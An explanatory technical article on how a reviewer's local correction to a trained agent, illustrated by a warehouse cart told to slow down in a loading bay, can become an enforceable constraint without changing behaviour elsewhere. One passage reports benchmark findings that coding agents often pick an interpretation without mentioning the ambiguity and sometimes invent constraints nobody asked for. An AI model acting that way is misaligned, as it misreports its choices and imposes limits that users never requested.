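# Turning a Reviewer's Local Corrections into Guaranteed Constraints on an Agent's Behavior

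## What is a local correction, and what could be guaranteed about it?

A local correction is a request to change what an automated system does in one stated situation. It comes from a reviewer, a person who has watched the system work and is content with most of what it does. For example, a warehouse supervisor may want a robot to slow down near a door, or a company may want its software assistant to ask before deleting a customer's files. If a programmer had written the behavior as instructions, the correction would mean changing a few lines. But most of these systems now get their behavior from training, which spreads it over millions or billions of numbers, none of them specific to the door. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning, software verification and language-model editing have all worked on this problem, often using different terms. They ask how sure anyone can be that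 the system will follow the correction, and how the correction affects behavior the reviewer didn't mean to change.

### The agent and the cart

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it. Robots, game players and language models that use tools are all agents. The example throughout is a delivery cart in a warehouse. The cart's *state* is its situation, such as its position, its speed and the obstacles nearby. Its *action* is the speed and direction it sets for the next fraction of a second. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the cart observes to what it does. The *reward* is a number given at each step by the designers' scoring scheme, which might add points for a delivered parcel and deduct a little for every second on the way. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. An *episode*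 is one run from start to finish, here one delivery.

The standard mathematical description of this is the Markov decision process. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). A policy is a function π from states to actions. Many versions add a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the model assumes what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Anything a correction refers to therefore has to be part of the state. If the cart can't detect people, for example, no policy can follow the correction "slower when someone is in the bay".

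A cart travels at 3 m/s. A reviewer watches a recording, pauses it where the cart enters the loading bay, and says "slower in the loading bay". Suppose this means at most 1 m/s anywhere in the bay. The policy controlling the cart in the recording is the *base policy*. The correction's *scope* is the set of situations where it should apply, taking any exceptions into account. The *constraint* is "speed at most 1 m/s", a condition the behavior must meet rather than a goal that earns reward. If the brakes reduce the cart's speed by 1 m/s every second, slowing from 3 m/s to 1 m/s takes (3² − 1²) / (2 × 1) = 4 meters.

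### How much the reviewer has told the agent

The reviewer's correction tells the agent rather little. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classify the ways people can teach an agent. In a demonstration, the person shows the desired behavior, almost always at length and often for an entire episode; the reviewer would drive the whole delivery. In a pairwise preference, the person sees two runs and picks the better one, without saying what was wrong with the other. A correction refers to something the agent did, covers a small number of steps, and says how those steps should have gone. All of these fall far short of a full specification, which would define acceptable behavior in every possible situation.

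Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, represent a correction as a single inequality, in which the path the person supplies has a higher value than the one the robot had planned to take from that moment. The inequality doesn't imply that the supplied path is the best one. Wang and Fitzgerald found that such comparisons, drawn from 876 corrections by 120 people, were enough to learn useful estimates of what those people wanted. For the cart, "slower" establishes that 3 m/s in the bay is worse than some lower speed. It doesn't establish whether 2 m/s would be slow enough, and it doesn't apply to the corridor.

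A correction can also contain more than the person meant. When someone pushes a robot arm to bring a cup closer to the table, the push may also tilt the cup. If the robot treats every aspect of the push as deliberate, it learns preferences the person doesn't have, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call "unintended learning" in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. Their remedy was to let each push update only one feature of the task, the one that best matched the push.

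Spoken remarks have an advantage here because they name what they are about. "Slower in the loading bay" names a feature, speed, and a place, so it is already partway to what Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback, the class that contains rules and constraints. The tool that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi built for a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* goes further. When a player sees the computer-controlled Mario run into an enemy and die, she pauses, rewinds to the frame where it should have acted differently, and asks why it did not jump. She then uses menus to pick the features of the situation that matter, a better action, and a goal. Within about 5 to 30 seconds, the system trains a fix and applies it to every state that matches those features. These states are the correction's scope, which the player has chosen herself, perhaps without noticing how large it is.

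### Two promises: obedience and preservation

A reviewer who asks for a correction usually expects both *obedience* and *preservation*. Obedience means that the new policy π′ meets the constraint in every situation within the scope. Preservation means that the agent does what it did before in every situation s outside the scope, so π′(s) = π(s).

The cart could satisfy either one without the other. Suppose that engineers retrain it and it now drives at 1 m/s everywhere. It follows the correction perfectly but has become useless for deliveries. Suppose instead that they add a component that recognizes the bay by its yellow floor markings and leaves the policy alone everywhere else. The cart drives in the corridors exactly as before, but when pallets cover the markings, it goes through the bay at 3 m/s.

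*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) lists efficacy and locality as separate requirements for repairing a network. Efficacy means that the repaired network gives correct outputs for the known faulty inputs. Locality means that its behavior on dissimilar inputs stays the same. A third requirement, generalization, is that the repair should also work for inputs similar to the known faulty ones. In the cart example, a fix that works only at the exact spot where the reviewer stopped the recording does not satisfy the correction, because the correction applies to the whole bay.

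Preservation is judged against the old behavior, whether or not that behavior was good. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on editing language models, measures locality as the share of output tokens (the word pieces in which such models write) that agree between the original and edited models, without comparing them to a correct answer. If the base cart cuts a corner too closely, a correction that perfectly preserves the old behavior leaves it cutting that corner too closely.

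Training an agent to obey corrections does not ensure that it preserves its behavior elsewhere. *AeroRSI* (2026), on drones that navigate by spoken-style instructions, reports that a policy trained only on repairs tends to drift in states that needed none. Repairs contain many turns, so the drone starts turning elsewhere too. The training method therefore includes a second set of examples, taken from successful flights, solely to preserve the existing behavior.

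The promises can even contradict each other if the scope is too narrow. A cart that must enter the bay at 1 m/s has to start braking 4 meters before the threshold, in the corridor. If its driving must stay unchanged right up to the threshold, it cannot obey the correction. The scope therefore has to include the braking strip, although the reviewer never mentioned it.

### Three grades of guarantee

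"Guaranteed" can mean several things, all of them conditional. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) notes that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions built into the problem statement. Three grades of guarantee are enough for what follows.

**Proved on every run, given a model.** The constraint holds at every step of every episode, provided that the world behaves as the model describes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three things such a guarantee needs: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the cart, the model includes the brakes. If they always slow the cart by at least 1 m/s per second, braking 4 meters before the bay is provably enough. On a wet floor where the brakes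 manage only half of that, the same cart enters the bay at about 2.2 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is false on that floor. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a model that covers everything relevant the real system can do, even if the model must also include behavior that never occurs. For the cart, this means assuming a wet floor and braking 8 meters before the bay even on dry days.

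**Bounded on average or in probability.** This kind of guarantee allows violations but limits either their average cost or their probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two limits are not equivalent. Suppose each second the cart spends above the speed limit in the bay adds a *cost* of 1, tracked separately from the reward. A cart that speeds for half a second on every trip has an average cost of 0.5 per trip. So does a cart that speeds for ten seconds on one trip in 20 and keeps the limit on the rest. But the chance that a given trip contains a violation is 100% for the first cart and 5% for the second. A reviewer who worries about any speeding at all should ask for a limit on the probability, while one who worries about the total time spent speeding may prefer a limit on the average. Brunke and colleagues rank a limit on the average below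 a limit on the probability, in the same class as a penalty for violations.

When a constraint is **measured on tests only**, the only evidence for it is that the agent kept it in the trials. If the cart actually broke the limit on 3 trips in 100, a run of 100 test trips would still be clean about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that later trips resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose record of a million safe miles may stop being informative once other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

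Each promise is graded separately, so one fix can earn different grades for obedience and preservation. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) had a language model repair a robot-arm policy that misunderstood reworded instructions. The best repair changed 65 rows of the table in which the policy looks up the meaning of each token. If an instruction contains none of those tokens, the policy never reads the changed rows, so it outputs exactly the same movement as before when given the same camera image and random noise. Preservation is therefore proven for fixed inputs. The evidence for obedience comes from tests, in which 48 of 765 reworded instructions went from failure to success and 4 went from success to failure. The outcome did not change for any of the 430 instructions without an edited token, but this result is also a measurement, not a proof,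 because two simulations of the same episode can render the image slightly differently.

### Where the correction can go

Engineers can put the correction into the training objective, which penalizes violations so that the policy learns to keep the penalty low. They can instead leave the policy unchanged and add a *shield*, a filter that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that would break the constraint. A *patch* inside the policy changes its output only in chosen situations, as the Mario fix does, and some patches come with a proof. A *weight edit* directly changes selected parameters of the trained model, without ordinary retraining, as in the robot-arm repair. Finally, engineers can write the correction as a rule that the agent or a separate checker consults. The agent in *Kintsugi* (2026), for example, acts from a readable base of named rules, and a repair changes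 a few entries in it.

All of them respond to the same complaint. As *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) puts it, when a robot handles most of a task well but fails in one small region, updating the full policy treats a local failure as a global problem.

### Four outcomes, before and after

An evaluator can find out what a correction did by running the same episodes, from the same starting conditions, with both the base policy and the corrected one. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort each pair of runs into one of four outcomes. An episode is *rescued* if only the corrected policy succeeds, *kept* if both succeed, *harmed* if only the base policy succeeds, and *still failed* if neither does.

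In a hypothetical example, a cart makes 100 deliveries, 40 of them through the loading bay. A delivery succeeds if the parcel arrives on time and the cart never exceeds 1 m/s in the bay.

| Deliveries | Rescued | Kept | Harmed | Still failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bay | 30 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 52 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| All | 31 | 55 | 6 | 8 | 100 |

The success rate was 61% before the fix (kept plus harmed) and 86% after it (rescued plus kept). The gain of 25 points equals rescued minus harmed. Anyone who sees only the gain will miss the five deliveries outside the bay that now arrive late, perhaps because the cart crawls past any yellow paint.

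Real fixes can look much worse than this one. Huang and colleagues trained a small network, an editor, to adjust the movements of a robot-arm policy, and tested it on 18 simulated tasks that the editor had not been trained on. In one version, the success rate rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, with 36.8% of episodes going from failure to success and 10.2% going from success to failure. Those lost successes were about 44% of the episodes the base policy had solved. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since 2.0% of episodes also went from success to failure when Huang and colleagues simply ran the base policy a second time.

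The denominator therefore matters. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses the same four-way table to record how robot policies cope when the scene changes in the middle of a task. One policy had few successes to begin with, so its overall success fell the least, by 11.0 points, even though it lost the largest fraction of its earlier successes, 56.1%.

The table is also too coarse to show every violation of the promise to preserve behavior outside the bay. If a corrected cart takes a different aisle there and still arrives on time, it counts as kept even though its behavior has changed.

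## How does a reviewer's remark become a precise rule?

"Slower in the loading bay" leaves most of the rule unspecified. The supervisor didn't say whether the bay begins at the painted line or at the roller door a few meters before it, whether the ramp counts, or how much slower the cart should go. She also didn't say whether it should slow down at night, when it is empty, or when a truck is reversing toward it and it needs to get out of the way. She gave no reason for the correction, and knowing it would settle most of these questions. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that a driver may slow down near a construction zone out of general caution, out of concern for the workers, or because the driver believes a speed limit is in force.

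Imagine that the recording showed the cart carrying glass past a worker in the bay, over a rough floor, at 3 m/s. At least three rules fit the remark:

- **Place rule:** at most 1 m/s anywhere in the bay.
- **People rule:** at most 1 m/s within 5 meters of a person, anywhere in the warehouse.
- **Glass rule:** at most 1 m/s on rough floor while carrying glass.

All three would have slowed the cart in the recording. They come apart elsewhere:

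| Situation | Place rule | People rule | Glass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cart in a deserted bay | 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Empty cart passing a worker in a smooth corridor | 3 m/s | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Glass on a rough corridor floor, nobody near | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 1 m/s |

If the supervisor was worried about people and the engineers install the place rule, the cart slows down in an empty bay but still speeds past workers in the corridors. Proving that the cart obeys the place rule would not help her. Some systems parse a remark into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. Others use it to redraw a robot's forbidden zones or store it as a scoped rule for a coding agent. In every case, a person or a program has to supply the details the remark leaves out.

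### Letting the reviewer choose the features

In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's *Super Mario Bros.* tool, the player fills them in herself using menus. The computer-controlled Mario receives the game state as a short list of features: the contents of nine squares of terrain, the horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest enemy, whether a cliff is near, and a few other yes-or-no facts.

When a player asks why Mario didn't jump right, the tool simulates his chosen action and the jump for two seconds each and compares the outcomes. It also lists two features that often go with his choice, rates the danger, and searches for a change that would have led him to jump, such as a pipe in a certain square. The player then edits this explanation into a correction, such as "enemy at this distance, jump right, in order to kill the enemy".

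The tool next builds a small practice environment that matches the chosen features. Mario begins each attempt with the suggested action. He then follows his old policy, except for a 20% chance of a random move, which rises by 5 percentage points after every failure. He earns reward only for reaching the player's goal. Once he has reached it three times, the tool computes a new policy from this experience and replaces the old one with it in every state with the chosen feature values.

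This overwriting determines which situations the correction covers. If the player picks only the two enemy distances, the correction applies whatever the terrain. Nine squares with three possible contents each, combined with the five yes-or-no features that matter while Mario is alive, give about 630,000 combinations. Most never occur in play, but some might have a pit just behind the enemy, where jumping right could be fatal. Adding "no cliff near" to the correction would exclude those cases, if the player thinks of it. The cart's supervisor would face the same choice. Both "zone: bay" and "person near: yes" are true in the frame she is looking at, and selecting the first gives the place rule, while selecting the second gives the people rule.

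Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested the tool with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, on a level designed to make Mario fail in three places. Twelve got him to the end, and fixing the three bugs took 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried changing the reward and training eight new bots, which took between 3 and 7 hours. Six of those bots fixed two of the three bugs, and the other two fixed none. The study is good evidence that novices can write working corrections, but it provides no evidence of preservation because it didn't measure what the patches did in other situations. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals can produce unwanted behavior when they affect similar states, and suggest asking the user whether a patch should apply everywhere or only in the given place.

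Only 8 of the 13 players could make every change they wanted, partly because they couldn't select a feature that wasn't in the bot's menu.

### Treating a correction as evidence

A reviewer without a menu to choose from can still show what she wants through her actions. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on a robot arm as information about the goal. Traditionally, robot arms treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their planned path as soon as the person let go. The robot in the paper scores a path by adding up features, such as speed and height above the table, each multiplied by a weight. It doesn't know the right weights, so after a push it estimates the path the person wanted and shifts each weight in proportion to the change in that feature. If someone pushes a mug down toward the table, the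 arm keeps it low for the rest of the task.

Ten people corrected the arm in three tasks, and they used less time and force when it learned from their pushes. They rated its understanding at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for an arm that returned to its old path, but they didn't find it more predictable. The test was easy because in each task the robot considered only its speed and the one feature the participant had to correct.

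Words can narrow things down further. Abi Nader and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | push, words) ∝ P(push | θ) × P(words | push, θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is what the person wants, and P(θ) is how plausible that was beforehand. The other two factors are how likely a person who wants θ is to push like this and how likely they are to use these words. The sign ∝ means that the products must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

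For the cart, let θ be one of the three rules, each equally plausible at first. The supervisor takes the remote control and slows the cart as it carries glass past a worker in the loading bay. All three rules predict this equally well, so the slowdown doesn't change their probabilities, and neither would repeating it in the same situation. Then she says "slower in the loading bay". If a person with the place rule in mind would say this 60% of the time, and a person with either of the other rules in mind 20% of the time, the place rule now has a probability of 60% and the others 20% each. The next day she slows an empty cart in a deserted bay. If the place rule makes that 90% likely and each of the others makes it 10% likely, the probability of the place rule rises to 93%. Unlike the first slowdown, this one changes the probabilities because the rules make different predictions for the situation.

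QuickLAP works with weights on features, as Bajcsy and colleagues do. A language model identifies the features that the sentence concerns and proposes how far to shift each one's weight, with a confidence for each shift. The more precise the sentence, the more it counts relative to the push. With a prior variance of 1, a variance of 0.1 in the language model's estimate gives the proposed shift 91% of the influence and the push 9%; a variance of 10 reverses the two. The weights of other features barely change. "Slow down near schools" should change the speed but barely affect the choice of lane, which partly protects behavior the person was content with.

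In a simulated road scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with words and pushes, compared with 0.59 with pushes alone. Abi Nader and colleagues then had 15 non-experts correct a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. The combination had a lower error than pushes alone or a version that left the push out of the weight update. The participants' corrections were messier than the simulated ones. Some gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features, and one said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle. The researchers had shown the participants the behavior to teach, so the study didn't test how well the method works for someone who hasn't fully decided what she wants.

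*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues that when and where people step in gives clues to their goal. A supervisor who always takes over at the painted line probably has a different rule in mind from one who waits until a worker appears.

These methods learn only a preference. A cart that gives a large weight to driving slowly in the bay could still drive there at 2 m/s when a parcel is very late. If the supervisor meant a speed limit, someone has to turn the weight into one.

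### When the right rule is not among the candidates

Suppose the cart can no longer detect people, so only the place rule and the glass rule remain on its list. The supervisor, who cares about people, slows an empty cart beside a worker in a corridor. Both remaining rules make this correction unlikely, with probabilities of, say, 2% under the place rule and 1% under the glass rule. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 67% and 33%, which no longer show that both rules explain the correction very poorly.

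Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The hypothesis space is the set of goals a robot can consider, and it is misspecified if it leaves out what the person wants. One of their robots had a feature for a mug's height above the table but none for its tilt. When people pushed the arm to keep the mug upright, the robot interpreted the pushes as corrections to height, and its motion began to oscillate. More pushes of the same kind can't teach it about tilt. Letting each push update only the best-matching feature wouldn't help either, because that feature would still be the wrong one.

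Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well its candidate goals explain a correction before learning from it. The robot keeps a joint belief about the goal θ and a number β, which measures how closely the person's actions fit that goal. If the most likely β is low for every θ, no candidate goal explains the correction. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the correction and carry on.

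That calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot computes the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. Someone who wants the mug lower pushes straight down, which is close to the minimum, but someone twisting the mug upright uses a lot of force that doesn't change its height, so β is low. The robot then scales down its update according to the probability that the correction was about its known features, so at a probability of 10%, the weights move a tenth as far.

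In a test with 12 people, this reduced the error significantly when the corrections concerned a missing feature and made no significant difference otherwise. The method only keeps the robot from learning a wrong behavior, without teaching it the right one, and sometimes it fails to do even that. When participants guided the arm to keep the mug away from their bodies, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop on the table. From one such path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the participant cared about the laptop. The cart could make the same mistake if it only ever met workers in the bay, because every correction would fit the place rule very well until the cart met someone in a corridor.

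Adding more features is only a partial answer, because it also gives the robot more wrong goals that could fit any single correction. More varied corrections help, since eventually no wrong goal fits all of them.

### From "that run was bad" to the step that made it bad

Sometimes the reviewer watches a delivery and can say only whether it was acceptable, not when it went wrong. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses such verdicts to work out which steps broke a rule that nobody has written down. The method needs neither the cost nor the limit, but it assumes that a violation is permanent, so nothing the agent does later can make the run acceptable again.

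A network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. For a four-step delivery with factors 1, 0.99, 0.3 and 0.98, the product is 0.29, and nearly all of the drop comes from the third step. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the reviewer's verdicts. Steps that are also common in accepted runs end up with factors near 1, while steps that distinguish rejected runs get lower ones. The negative logarithm of each factor becomes that step's penalty, which here is about 1.2 for the third step and at most 0.02 for the others. If the network's predictions are right, keeping the average total penalty of a run below 0.105 makes at least 90% of runs acceptable.

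To save the reviewer's time, Low and colleagues ask for verdicts on the runs where the network's estimate of total cost is most uncertain. They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, and the average cost stayed below the limit on every task, even with only 1,000 labeled runs per task. But the verdicts came from the simulator, which gave one every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks. Such frequent verdicts narrow down when a violation happened far more than a single verdict at the end of a delivery.

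They also ran a small test with human verdicts. A person watched 100 runs of a simulated two-legged runner and marked those in which it fell within 150 steps. After training, 66.7% of the test runs were free of falls, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% for two other methods. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only 30 test runs. A third of the runs still broke a rule as simple as "don't fall over", so a rule learned from verdicts needs checking before anyone enforces it.

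### When to ask instead of guessing

The agent infers all this to avoid asking a question that the reviewer could often answer in seconds. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) weighs the expected harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the supervisor's time and a question takes one. If the place rule has a 60% probability of being right, guessing it wastes four minutes on average, so the cart should ask. At 93%, the expected loss is 0.7 minutes and the cart can go ahead. If a wrong guess could injure someone, the cart should ask even at 93%.

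Language models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on placing pieces according to instructions of varying ambiguity. With text input, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8% and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that the most common failure on single-turn tasks was to pick a likely meaning and write the code without mentioning the ambiguity. Other agents invented a constraint, or asked something like "Can you provide more details?", which leaves the user to guess what is missing.

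A reviewer's correction can be factually wrong, so asking the reviewer isn't always the best way to check it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) has the agent choose between questioning the speaker and checking the world. If the supervisor says "slow down, the floor in the bay is wet", the cart may learn more from its wheel sensors than from asking her whether she is sure.

A useful question presents the alternatives. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot that finds several behaviors compatible with an instruction lists them and asks which one the person meant. *Knowing When to Yield* credits Deits and colleagues with choosing the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. If the place rule has a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, "Should an empty cart slow down in a deserted bay?" is expected to remove 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and "Should an empty cart slow down for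 people in the corridors?" is expected to remove 0.72. The cart should therefore ask about the deserted bay first.

If the supervisor answers yes, only the place rule remains of the three, and the engineers can write it down: whenever the cart's position is inside the bay's boundary on the map, its speed is at most 1 m/s, at any hour and with any load. She still hasn't mentioned the reversing truck, and none of the cart's questions would have prompted her to.

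## Why does a fix in one place change behavior elsewhere?

The supervisor's limit of 1 m/s applies only inside the bay, but a cart that obeys it will also drive differently in the corridors on its way to the bay and after leaving it. If engineers retrain the policy to make the cart obey the limit, it may also drive differently in aisles unrelated to the bay.

### Before the bay: braking starts in the corridor

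Suppose the cart slows from speed v to speed u at a constant rate b. This takes (v − u)/b seconds at an average speed of (v + u)/2, so the cart covers (v² − u²)/(2b) meters. With b = 1 m/s², this gives the 4 meters the cart needs to slow from 3 m/s to 1 m/s.

Now let d be the distance to the bay, with the cart heading straight for it and no way to turn off. It can still enter at 1 m/s or less only if the braking distance fits into d, so (v² − 1)/(2b) ≤ d. Rearranged, this is

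v² ≤ 1 + 2bd

The states that satisfy this inequality form the *safe set*, the states from which the cart can obey the constraint now and at all later times. Inside the bay, d is 0 and the limit is the original 1 m/s. With b = 1 m/s², the highest safe speed is 1.7 m/s at 1 meter from the bay, 2.2 m/s at 2 meters and 3 m/s at 4 meters.

All other states form the *losing set*, from which the cart can no longer avoid a violation. A cart moving at 3 m/s, 3 meters from the bay, hasn't broken any rule yet, but it is in the losing set because even at full braking it will cross the line at about 1.7 m/s.

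A check that runs only inside the bay therefore comes too late. The cart enters at 3 m/s, brakes, and exceeds the limit for the first 4 meters. Checking one decision ahead hardly helps. If the cart chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, it covers 0.3 meters between decisions at full speed, so it would start braking about 0.3 meters before the line and enter at 2.9 m/s.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car that must not hit the car ahead. The car's safe set has the same form: the gap must exceed v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the strongest braking. The paper's repair method works backwards from a predicted collision to an earlier action that could have prevented it. It mostly changed actions near the edge of the losing set, even when the researchers specified only that collisions were forbidden.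 Both safe sets have one-line formulas because the vehicles move in a straight line with constant braking. For more complicated machines, computing the set exactly can be intractable.

This effect is limited, at least for the cart. At 3 m/s, the cart satisfies the inequality everywhere beyond 4 meters, so the rule requires no change there.

### After the bay: the cart is late

The bay is 10 meters long. The base cart crossed it in 3.3 seconds, and the corrected cart needs 10. Braking beforehand adds 0.7 seconds of delay, and so does returning to 3 m/s afterwards if the cart speeds up at the rate it brakes. The cart is then 8 seconds behind its old schedule. It may now reach a fire door as it is closing, when previously the door was open, or meet a forklift pulling out that would previously have been gone by then. The cart is also moving at 1 m/s in a stretch of corridor where it may never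 have driven that slowly in training.

*Distribution shift* means that the situations an agent meets differ from those it was trained on. An agent can cause this shift itself, because its actions affect what it observes next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes the problem for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose such a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and an episode has T decisions. A mistake can lead to a situation its training didn't cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The expected number of mistakes can then reach the order of T²ε. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 10 mistakes per episode, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

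The corrected cart is worse off than the copying policy in one respect. The copying policy enters unfamiliar situations only when it makes a mistake, but the corrected cart can enter them on every trip through the bay because the correction delays it each time.

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

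1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.

The policy thus learns from the situations its own actions lead to. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost grows with uTε instead of T²ε. With u = 3, uTε is 0.3 in the example above. The engineers would let the cart drive with the speed limit in place and have someone label what it should do at the closing door.

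Robotics groups still use the idea, usually by having an operator take over only when the robot is about to fail. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can rewind to a moment in the last five seconds and take over from there. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a similar rewind that also keeps the robot's rejected attempt as an example of what not to do.

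Researchers disagree about how badly errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the guaranteed worst case grows only in proportion to T, rather than quadratically, if the expert is deterministic, one policy serves all time steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the copy worse relative to the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that for actions such as speeds and steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems that naturally damp out disturbances. Planning several actions at once or using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can avoid this. In the experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution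 in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors mattered but didn't by themselves explain how often a robot should stop to look again. All of this work concerns policies running as trained, so none of these bounds covers a policy that someone slows down afterwards.

The closest experiment to "slower in this region" is probably in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025). A robot arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person reached in to take the green ones. One safety filter slowed or stopped the arm along its planned path, and another pushed it away from the person. The arm completed the task in 80% of runs with the slowing filter, 43% with the pushing filter, and 77% with no filter, though every unfiltered run violated the safety constraint. The pushing filter often moved the arm into positions missing from its training data, and the arm had difficulty recovering.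 Each percentage comes from only 30 runs, but the gap between the filters is large.

This is encouraging for the cart, which also slows down without changing its route. But Römer and colleagues had prepared for the slowdown by leaving speed out of the policy's observations, so the policy can't distinguish a slow arm from a fast one. If the cart's policy observes its speed, moving at 1 m/s just past the bay is a new situation. Removing speed from its inputs would fix that, but the policy could then no longer keep a speed limit on its own, and a separate component would have to do it. In either case, the forklift can still move during the extra 8 seconds.

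### Inside the network: shared parameters

If engineers enforce the limit by retraining, the correction can also spread to places the cart reaches at the same time and speed as before. Consider a toy policy with two parameters, a and c, which sets the speed to

v = a + cz

where z is the amount of yellow floor paint in view, from 0 to 1. The bay has z = 1, a plain corridor has z = 0, and a packing aisle with a few yellow lines has z = 0.5. The base policy has a = 3 and c = 0, so the cart does 3 m/s everywhere.

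The engineers now train the policy to do 1 m/s in the bay, using the loss ½(v − 1)². To reduce the loss, a gradient step subtracts from each parameter the step size times the error times that parameter's effect on v. The error is 3 − 1 = 2. In the bay, raising either parameter by 1 raises v by 1. With a step size of 0.25, both parameters fall by 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the policy becomes v = 2.5 − 0.5z.

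| Situation | Base policy | One step on the bay | Many steps on the bay | Many steps on bay and corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay (z = 1) | 3 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Packing aisle (z = 0.5) | 3 m/s | 2.25 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Corridor (z = 0) | 3 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |

Training on the bay alone gives v = 2 − z, which meets the correction exactly but reduces speed in the corridor by a third. The engineers can find a better solution, v = 3 − 2z, by adding corridor examples with a target speed of 3 m/s. Speed in the packing aisle still drops to 2 m/s because the training examples don't include it. Adding aisle examples wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no choice of the two parameters gives 1 m/s in the bay and 3 m/s in both the corridor and the aisle.

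The size of each side effect depends on a product of two gradients. Here a gradient is a pair of numbers giving the effect of each parameter on v. It is (1, 1) in the bay, (1, 0.5) in the aisle and (1, 0) in the corridor. Multiplying the bay's gradient entry by entry with each of these and adding the results gives 2 for the bay, 1.5 for the aisle and 1 for the corridor, the same proportions in which the first step lowered the three speeds. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) defines *interference* as this inner product of two gradients. In a real network, gradients have millions or billions of entries. They also change during training, so the product predicts the side effect only for small steps. A product of zero would mean approximately no side effect for such a step, but engineers don't want zero everywhere, because the same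 effect lets a correction at one spot in the bay carry over to the rest of it.

*MorphAct* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured interference in π0.5, a large robot policy that takes camera images and instructions. The researchers took 65 simple manipulation tasks, made a single gradient step to improve one of them, and checked the loss on the other 64. All 260 such steps reduced the loss on the intended task, by 2.4% on average. Each step also raised the loss on 22 to 46 of the other tasks, with a median of 32, or half. Loss here measures error in predicting demonstrated movements, so a small rise doesn't necessarily make the robot fail.

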